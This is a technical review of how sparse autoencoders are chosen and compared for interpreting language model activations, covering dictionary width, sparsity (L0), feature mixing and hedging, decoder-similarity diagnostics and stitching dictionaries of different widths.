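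A looser version of the rule is to stop once reconstruction has roughly levelled off. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that store an image as a function from positions to pixel values. It sweeps four widths and five values of $k$ for each type of network, and picks 4,096 latents with $k$ = 32. For one type, doubling the width beyond 2,048 improved image quality by less than 0.5 decibels on average, so reconstruction alone gives little reason to go wider.

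The paper's "decisive criterion" for the extra width is how small a part of the image each latent responds to. But latents became more localised with every increase in width, so this criterion favours 8,192, the widest setting in the sweep. The paper also reports that at least 85% of latents stay in use at the chosen setting, and that many die when $k$ is 16 or less at widths of 4,096 and above. These are good reasons to avoid narrower or sparser settings, but they don't justify choosing 4,096 over 8,192.

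### A loss threshold

A developer can also decide how much damage to the language model's predictions is acceptable and take the narrowest dictionary that stays within the limit. This suits someone who wants a dictionary that is faithful enough but no larger than necessary. The result depends on how they measure the damage. Leask and colleagues report the share of the loss that each SAE recovers:

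$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the activations removed. Zero ablation replaces every activation with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the average activation, which preserves whatever all tokens have in common. Mean ablation usually raises the loss less, so it gives the same SAE a lower score.

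With an illustrative threshold of 0.97 (Leask and colleagues don't propose one), the narrowest dictionary that qualifies against zero ablation has 12,288 latents. Only the dictionary with 98,304 latents reaches the threshold against mean ablation. The choice of baseline changes the selected width by a factor of eight, although both columns describe the same eight SAEs.

Across the table, the shortfall from a perfect score is about two thirds as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation, which implies that mean ablation does about two thirds as much damage to this model as zero ablation does. A threshold of 0.97 against zero ablation is therefore equivalent to about 0.956 against mean ablation. The narrowest width that meets either threshold is 12,288.

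This conversion doesn't carry over to other models. Leask and colleagues also list a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, which recovers 0.983 of the loss against zero ablation and 0.980 against mean ablation, so the baseline makes little difference there. A limit on delta loss would avoid the problem of baselines, but researchers would still have to decide how large an increase in loss to accept.

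### The shortest total description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule that makes width costly. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: first the latent values for every token, then the decoder that turns them back into activations. The decoder's cost is fixed, so with enough tokens the latent values account for nearly all of the length. For each token, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. Identifying one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value takes another $B$ bits, so the description length per token is at most about

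$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose setting a tolerance for error and choosing, from the SAEs that meet it, the one with the shortest description. They call this an MDL-SAE, after the minimal description length principle. They justify the rule by Occam's razor, the principle that a shorter explanation is better, other things being equal. They add that people must be able to understand each latent separately, since a compressed file can be short and still unreadable.

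For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the real SAE because that SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the two alternatives lose no information.

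Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The latents in very wide, sparse dictionaries looked like whole digits from the dataset, and those in narrow, dense ones looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. This result rests on looking at a sample of latents, and digits have more obvious parts than a language model's activations do.

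Researchers can also use the rule to decide when a combination of features should have its own latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue". The table compares the two dictionaries, using the shortest average code for latents that fire at these rates.

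| How often both are present | Latents | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of tokens (independent) | Three, split | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens (correlated) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of tokens (correlated) | Three, split | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The split always lowers L0, so a developer who cares only about sparsity would want it, but the split shortens the description only when the two concepts occur together often enough.

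For Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries, again with 7 bits per value, the formula gives 584 bits at the narrowest width and 1,035 at the widest, rising with each increase in width. The rule therefore always picks the narrowest dictionary within the error tolerance. Its width is 6,144 if the mean squared error has to be below 1.7, and 12,288 if it has to be below 1.5. The rule would be more useful if a developer had several sparsity levels at each width, because there would then be dictionaries with the same error to compare, but the developer would still have to use judgement to set the tolerance.

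### The best score on the task at hand

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width suits every purpose. Their evidence includes experiments that moved latents between these same GPT-2 dictionaries. They advise users to try several widths and choose the one that works best for their task, but acknowledge that their methods don't show which width that will be.

This is the only rule based directly on what the user wants, but it requires a score the user trusts. If the user chooses the dictionary and reports its performance on the same data, the results will also look better than they are, because the best of 20 dictionaries leads partly by luck.

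*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds various sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents. For each penalty, it considers only the strengths at which reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. From these, it picks the one with the highest average monosemanticity, a score for how consistently a latent responds to one kind of thing.

The search and some of the reported results use the same validation data. The paper argues that this doesn't bias label-based measures, such as whether a latent's images belong to one class, because neither selection criterion uses labels. This argument is reasonable for those measures, but it doesn't apply to monosemanticity. The search selected for monosemanticity, so any improvement in that score on the same data would come partly from the selection.

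### How published studies choose and report

Many researchers combine several criteria without saying how much weight they give each one. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. They swept two widths, 8 and 32 times the size of the activations, and five values of $k$: 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200. They compared reconstruction error, sparsity and the share of latents that ever fired.

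The two widths reconstructed activations about equally well, and the narrower one did slightly better on HuBERT at low L0. Aparin and colleagues chose the narrower width, which has 6,144 latents, with $k$ = 50, as the "best compromise" between fidelity, sparsity and compression. The choice of width is fairly easy to justify, since the narrower one takes less compute and loses little, but choosing 50 over 75 depends on how much someone values sparsity.

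They used this setting for all their later experiments. In the most practical one, steering reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70%. They retrained with another random seed to see whether the same latents would reappear, but they didn't repeat the steering experiment at the other width or with another $k$. None of their three selection criteria measures how well a dictionary works for steering, so there is no particular reason to expect that the setting they chose is the best for steering, or that it happened to work unusually well.

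In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use an SAE to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They chose 3,000 latents with $k$ = 50 using heuristics such as the numbers of dead latents and coherent features. They also tried widths of 4,000 and 5,000 and $k$ values of 10 and 25, and found no consistent pattern in how these changes affected the number and types of features.

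This could equally mean that the setting doesn't matter or that the features changed each time in ways that were hard to predict. The second possibility would be worse for anyone relying on a particular list. Tjuatja and Neubig list the features from a single run for each comparison, so readers can't tell which of them would appear at another setting.

A study can also examine its latents thoroughly but not its choice of dictionary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary text. In their main experiments, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text raised the activation of 45% to 90% of these latents. They then used another language model to write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents, and concluded that none tracked reasoning itself.

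They covered six models, several layers and two reasoning datasets, and repeated one experiment with two other ways of ranking latents. But they list only one dictionary configuration for each model. For Gemma 3, it has 16,384 latents and a small L0, the same width and sparsity label as in the release's sample code. They give no reason for this choice in their list of settings.

Sparsity could matter a good deal here, because Ma and colleagues theorize that sparse codes tend to keep a simple cue, such as the word "wait", and drop the more varied activity that accompanies it. In their model of a TopK SAE, the upper limit on how much of that activity survives rises with the number of active latents. Trying a denser dictionary would therefore be a natural test, and one was available because Gemma Scope 2 offers 12 combinations of width and L0 for the residual stream at two of the three layers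 they studied in the 4B model.

Their results on other models offer only a hint. Inserting words had a much weaker effect on Gemma 2 (an average shift of 0.21 to 0.29 standard deviations) than on Gemma 3 (0.54 to 1.47). The Gemma 2 dictionaries also come from a different release, and the paper doesn't give their L0, so the difference could come from the model or the dictionary. The broader conclusion looks sturdier, since Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning feature in any of the six models, whose dictionaries had between 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

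Some papers repeat a main result across a sweep. Cunningham and colleagues' central claim was that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by older methods. They checked this at several widths, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, and interpretability scores remained high. All of these dictionaries had the same sparsity penalty, so the check covers only width.

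*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) focuses on how SAE width affects unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. It trains a separate SAE for each model, layer and width, with the same architecture and sparsity settings, so that differences can be attributed mainly to width. However, L0 can still change with width under a fixed penalty, as the GPT-2 table shows.

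Disagreements between research groups can also reveal that a result depends on how a group built its dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues discuss an earlier study of robot-control networks, which found that most SAE latents had memorised particular episodes and that at most one in ten was general. The earlier group trained its SAE on the average of all the tokens in a camera frame. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on each token separately, named latents by a fixed rule, and found many that kept their meaning in new episodes. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the two pipelines. Since they changed both the training data and the naming method, their comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the dictionary.

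## Toy models and theory on choosing the sparsity level

Most rules for picking a dictionary treat L0 as a matter of preference. Fewer active latents are easier to read, more of them give a better reconstruction, and each developer settles on a balance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) that a given set of activations has a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at a different one learns the wrong directions. If they are right, two dictionaries from a sweep over L0 differ in more than their level of detail, and a latent in one of them might mix concepts that the language model represents separately.

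### Why the argument starts with artificial data

Researchers can't check an SAE against a language model's true features because those features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that an SAE's real quality can be computed only on synthetic data. To make this data, researchers choose the feature directions, decide how often each one fires, and add up the active ones to produce artificial activations. They train an SAE on these activations alone, then compare its latents with the original directions. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

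Because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a toy model, they know the true L0, which is the average number of features active on an input. They can also build the correct SAE by hand, by copying the true directions into the encoder and decoder. They can then score it on the measures people use to rank SAEs trained on language models, where neither the true L0 nor the correct SAE is known.

Toy models are limited because their data contain only what the researchers put in. Every feature is a single direction, and activations are sums of features, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. SAEs are designed for exactly this kind of data, so a failure on it is worrying, while a success is weaker evidence. A developer also can't use the L0 that works in a toy model to choose the L0 for Gemma.

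### Five features

The smaller toy model has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional average L0. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0, but none of each other's features. The researchers had started this second SAE at the correct solution, so training moved it away from that solution, and a bad starting point can't explain the result.

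When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the same four latents took on a negative amount of feature 0. This could be a bigger problem in practice, because most pairs of topics in ordinary text rarely appear together. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "minus Harry Potter" only because the two seldom occur on the same token.

They also varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping L0 at 1.8. Mixing rose and fell with the correlation and was absent at zero. With the correlation fixed at 0.4 or −0.4, mixing grew as they lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents were too distorted for them to tell which feature each one was supposed to represent.

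### Fifty features

The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. The most common feature fires about seven times as often as the rarest, and randomly generated correlations link each feature to many others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | Every latent mixes several features; those for common features are the worst |
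| 11 (correct) | Every latent matches one true feature |
| 18 (too high) | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. The LessWrong post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed feature 0, which was correlated with all the others, into every other latent. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong but in no consistent way, and at 8 most were badly wrong. According to the post, training pushes the SAE away from the correct solution when L0 is too low. When L0 is too high, many solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, and nothing in training favors the correct one.

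In another experiment that fits this account, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training, always finishing at the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 still learned the right features, but when the starting value was 2, many latents were still wrong at the end. A developer who is unsure of the right L0 would therefore do better to start too high and lower it during training.

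### Reconstruction favours the wrong dictionary

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE with its mixed-up latents had a mean squared error of 2.73 on 100,000 samples from the 50-feature model. This was 44% lower than the correct SAE's error of 4.88 at the same L0.

This happens because a typical input has about 11 active features and the correct dictionary can represent only five of them, so the reconstruction omits the other six. A latent that mixes in some of the features that usually occur with its own recovers part of what is missing, but on other inputs it adds features that aren't present. On average, this mixing reduces the reconstruction error.

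The correct SAE had the higher error at L0s below 11. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a LessWrong post about the same toy model, describes the extreme case, an L0 of 1, where the trained latents have "virtually no relation" to the true features but still reconstruct better than they do. Someone who used the common rule of fixing L0 and keeping the dictionary with the lowest error would discard the correct one.

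Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the experiments with two theorems. The first covers the smallest case, in which two features at right angles sometimes occur together and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The SAE has no offsets, and its encoder and decoder share directions. Under these assumptions, the dictionary with the lowest expected error has a latent that mixes the two features.

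In their numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and the remaining 20% of inputs are empty. The true L0 is therefore 1.2. The table gives the squared error for the correct dictionary, the mixture they calculate, and a third dictionary that isn't part of their proof.

| Latents | Error when only feature 1 is present | Error when both are present | Expected error |
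|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1; feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 60:40 mixture of the two; feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Feature 1; equal mixture of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly by having one latent for feature 1 and another for the combination, like "blue square" in the earlier example. So a low L0 can produce both noisy blends and clean-looking latents for combinations. Someone browsing the dictionary might find the combination latents quite convincing.

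The second theorem extends the argument to any number of features, with a TopK SAE that has one latent per feature and again no offsets. Suppose that on some inputs, latent $i$ fires while another feature $j$ is present but doesn't make it into the top $K$. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If someone starts from the correct dictionary and tilts latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error changes at the rate

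$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{P}(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

The strengths are positive, so the rate is negative and a small tilt always lowers the loss. The tilt raises the loss on other inputs only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

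The theorem applies whenever *some* inputs have more than $K$ active features, even if $K$ is not below the true average. If the number of active features varies between tokens, a plain TopK SAE with $K$ set to the exact average still has to leave features out on tokens with more than $K$, so the theorem implies some mixing in that case too. BatchTopK largely avoids this by using more latents on tokens with many active features and fewer on the rest.

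*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which a BatchTopK SAE came close to only 3 of 3,200 true features while TopK recovered 99.9%, although the above would suggest that BatchTopK is better at recovering features. It attributes the difference to TopK's stricter limit on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK separately and expected their BatchTopK results to carry over. The two methods can evidently behave very differently on the same data, so L0 is at best one of several things a developer has to get right.

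An SAE can also have low reconstruction error when far too many of its latents are active. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on data with 256 true features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but about ten times too many latents were active. Across all the runs, the SAEs matched 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.42%.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

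Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had already shown in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer total latents than features mixes correlated features together, a problem they call feature hedging. *Sparse but Wrong* treats the effect of a low L0 as another version of the same problem.

The simplest case has two features and a single latent. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Suppose it fires with a value of 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The decoder can add some of feature 2 through the latent's direction, and some through the fixed offset that it adds to every reconstruction. Squared error is lowest when the offset contains the average amount of feature 2 on inputs without feature 1, and the latent makes up the difference on inputs with it. If both features have strength 1, the latent should contain this much of feature 2:

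$$\varepsilon = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

The table compares this with what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained such SAEs.

| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted $\varepsilon$ | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only; the offset contains 0.2 of feature 2 |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
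| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of feature 2 |

A stronger penalty helps only in the positively correlated case. There, mixing feature 2 into the encoder makes the latent fire on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, which raises L0. In the last row, and where feature 2 never occurs alone, mixing causes no extra firing, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. The SAE learned both correlated features perfectly when Chanin and colleagues gave it a second latent.

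The calculation may also resolve a conflict within *Sparse but Wrong*. According to the second theorem, mixing features reduces the error whenever they occur together, and the mixing should always be positive. In the five-feature experiments, however, mixing was negative for negatively correlated features and absent for uncorrelated ones, even though two independent features that each fire 40% of the time coincide on 16% of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula, where every quantity is positive. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem's SAE has no offsets. An offset can absorb the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to account for how that amount varies with their own feature, which is what correlation measures.

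Theorists still disagree about what causes features to mix. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that features mix because they co-occur often, whether or not they are correlated. The distinction matters for real dictionaries because two very common features can co-occur often without being correlated.

Making a dictionary wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one covers the case. For example, a latent for US cities might not fire on "Detroit" because Detroit has its own latent. Sparsity pressure causes absorption and reconstruction error causes hedging, so narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption tends to increase hedging.

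To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues took a trained dictionary with $L$ latents, added 64 new ones, and trained both the original and the extended version on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should move out of it. They define the hedging degree as

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\rVert\Big)$$

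Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s direction in the extended dictionary and its direction in the original. The first term is the size of $\delta_i$'s component along the 64 new directions. The second is the same quantity for 64 random directions, which corrects for chance.

Experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it was still above zero at the widest setting. In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most in the opposite direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in these and other links. This is expected if the general "rel" latent had been carrying part of the more specific style-sheet feature.

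L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree across a range from about 5 to 200. This seems to conflict with the later paper, but hedging degree would probably miss most of the mixing that a low L0 causes. It measures what changes when an SAE gets more latents, and extra latents don't raise the limit on how many can fire at once.

Matryoshka training, as in Gemma Scope 2, reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the innermost level of the dictionary has to work alone as a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by weighting each level's loss about 0.75 times as much as that of the next level out.

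### Width changes the best L0

The true L0 of the data is the right target only if the SAE has enough latents to represent every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the 50-feature experiment with 25 latents. Ideally, an SAE this narrow would learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6 rather than the data's true L0 of 11, but even these contained parts of the features that had no latent.

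The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The true L0 is 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45, and considered 25 a good setting for most SAE types.

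No type of SAE fully recovered the features at any L0. The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences it catches). The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

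Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so the best L0 depends partly on the use. A researcher who wants to catch every instance of a concept would prefer a higher L0 than a researcher who wants to trust each firing, even when both know the true features.

### A measure that needs only the decoder

For a real model, developers need some sign of a wrong L0 that doesn't require knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the decoder pairwise cosine similarity, which is the average similarity between the directions of two latents, ignoring sign:

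$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

Here $h$ is the width, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the sum covers each of the $h(h-1)/2$ pairs once. The reasoning is that when an SAE mixes a common feature into many latents, those latents all point partly the same way. If the true features are at right angles, and latents $i$ and $j$ contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of another, shared feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, if both amounts are 0.3, the similarity is 0.09. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative mixing from cancelling. If mixing is least at the correct L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest there.

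In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, as it should. When the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the features overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

JumpReLU SAEs also had their minimum at an L0 of 11. A wide range of sparsity penalties produced an L0 close to 11, so training in this toy model tended to reach the correct L0 without it being specified in advance.

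Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a dictionary with a shared feature mixed into at least two latents has a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one with perfectly separate features at right angles, but they don't prove that the lowest value in a sweep belongs to the correct L0. In a real model the true features overlap, and related concepts may well have similar directions without any mixing. Even random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained 0.1 of the same feature, this would add only 0.01 to the similarity of each pair, so a fairly small change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ could reflect widespread mixing or have another cause.

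### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 500 million tokens and three seeds for each L0. To check $c_{\text{dec}}$ against an independent measure, they ran sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier limited to a few latents can predict a labelled concept.

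On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200, just above the range where it rose sharply, and sparse probing performance also peaked there.

A second sweep on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used 1 billion tokens. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The bend in the curve again coincided with the best probing scores. At L0s well above the best level, JumpReLU lost much less probing performance than BatchTopK.

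The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing performance on a sparsity range is impressive because $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't use any labels. But the best probing results match the bend in the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve rather than its minimum, and researchers have to judge by eye where the curve bends. The choice of sparsity may also make only a modest difference to probing, as the F1 scores plotted for layer 12 lie roughly between 0.78 and 0.84. Good probing scores also don't prove that the latents are the model's true features, because a latent could be a useful detector and still contain a little of several other features.

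Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. They say $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at identifying the best one, and they recommend using it alongside tests like sparse probing where possible. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled tasks may not exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

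A dictionary may have no single best L0. The researchers projected activations onto each latent's direction and examined the distribution of the projections. A latent that mixes many features should produce a wide spread around zero, because it overlaps slightly with almost any input. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but there was also a large group of strong projections that was absent at 200. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. This could also explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, is less harmed by a high L0.

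All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. Some concepts in language models may have a more complicated shape. For example, researchers have found days and months arranged in circles. The paper doesn't examine what the correct L0 would mean for such concepts.

### What this implies for public dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also surveyed the SAEs that are listed in both SAELens and Neuronpedia and have a reported L0, and found that most have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse, and suspect that this is one reason steering with SAE latents often disappoints.

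The comparison is fairly direct for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers put the correct L0 at about 200 to 250 and the default dictionary on Neuronpedia averages about 80. The default has half as many latents as the SAEs in their first sweep, and a narrower dictionary should have a lower best L0, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The conclusion is more of a guess for other models, because the survey covers many models, layers and widths, while the researchers estimated the correct L0 for only a few layers of two small models.

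Gemma Scope 2's advice to use an L0 of 30 to 60 doesn't contradict the Gemma 2 results, because it concerns Gemma 3, a different family of models, and SAEs that Google trained with the Matryoshka method. The Gemma 2 results don't show how many features are active on a token in Gemma 3. The advice also isn't evidence against a correct L0 near 200, since McDougall and colleagues recommend the range as useful for most tasks and don't say that it recovers the true features.

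The two sides may also want different things from a dictionary. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at L0s of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. As L0 rose, a smaller share of latents had written descriptions good enough to predict when they fire. Someone who mainly browses latents and reads their descriptions could reasonably prefer an L0 of 50 to one of 200, even if the denser dictionary is closer to the truth.

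Anyone with the published files could test part of this, because calculating $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires only the decoder's directions, without running the language model or training anything. In Gemma Scope 2, if $c_{\text{dec}}$ were much lower for the dictionaries with a target L0 of 150 than for those with a target of 50, that would suggest that the recommended level is too low. If the values were about the same, 50 would probably not be badly wrong by this measure. This test couldn't confirm a best value near 200, though, because the densest dictionaries in the release have a target L0 of 150.

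## Direct comparison of dictionaries of different size and sparsity

Researchers who find a latent for a concept often report that the model has a feature for it, and those who find none may report that it doesn't. Both claims are about the model, but the evidence comes only from the dictionary they searched. Because a real model's true features are unknown, researchers can only compare dictionaries with one another. If a latent in one dictionary has no counterpart in another, they can ask whether the second dictionary lacks the information or represents it differently.

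### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries of different widths by moving latents between them, which they call SAE stitching. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per active latent, so anyone can add or remove a term without retraining. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, calculate the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every direction in the narrower one, and keep the highest value.
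2. If that value is below a threshold, label the latent "novel". Otherwise, label it a "reconstruction latent", because the narrower dictionary already has something similar.
3. Add the novel latents to the narrower dictionary one by one, and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Link any two latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity is above the threshold. For each linked group, remove the narrower dictionary's latents, insert the wider dictionary's in their place, and measure the error again.

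The last step has to be a swap because adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart would duplicate the counterpart's contribution and usually increase the error.

Leask and colleagues chose the threshold by adding latents individually and measuring the change in error. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose highest similarity was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the dividing line was about 0.4. A similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as a match in Gemma but not in GPT-2, so the share of novel latents isn't comparable between the two models.

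Leask and colleagues' two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries have 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger one, 657 latents (43%) have no close match in the smaller. When they compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match, so most of this mismatch comes from the change in width.

One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest relatives in the narrower dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3, so someone browsing that dictionary would find no latent for the phrase. The narrower dictionary might still have represented "make sure" with some combination of other latents, but the reconstruction errors suggest that it loses part of the information:

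| Width | Error when the "make sure" latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Error rises for both dictionaries on these inputs, but it rises twice as much for the one without the latent. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657.

Adding the novel latents to the narrower dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The wider dictionary's error is 2.22, so missing latents explain roughly half of the gap. The effect of swaps on error is less clear. Leask and colleagues write in their main text that swaps also reduce the error on average, but in a plot caption that swapping "generally increases" it. Both could be true if most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot. Swaps almost always lower L0, so the wider dictionary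 describes similar information with fewer active latents.

This is good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but the count of novel latents is approximate. The "blue square" direction from the worked example has a similarity of 2/3 with "blue", 2/3 with "square" and 1/3 with "large". It is an exact combination of those three, but would count as novel at a threshold of 0.7. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions just counts as a match, with a similarity of 0.71 to each, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel. Some of the 657 could therefore be combinations of latents that the narrower dictionary already has.

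### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their wider GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of about four to reconstruct each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby include sports, references to Ireland and words that start with R. Those for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, surprisingly, Californian cities.

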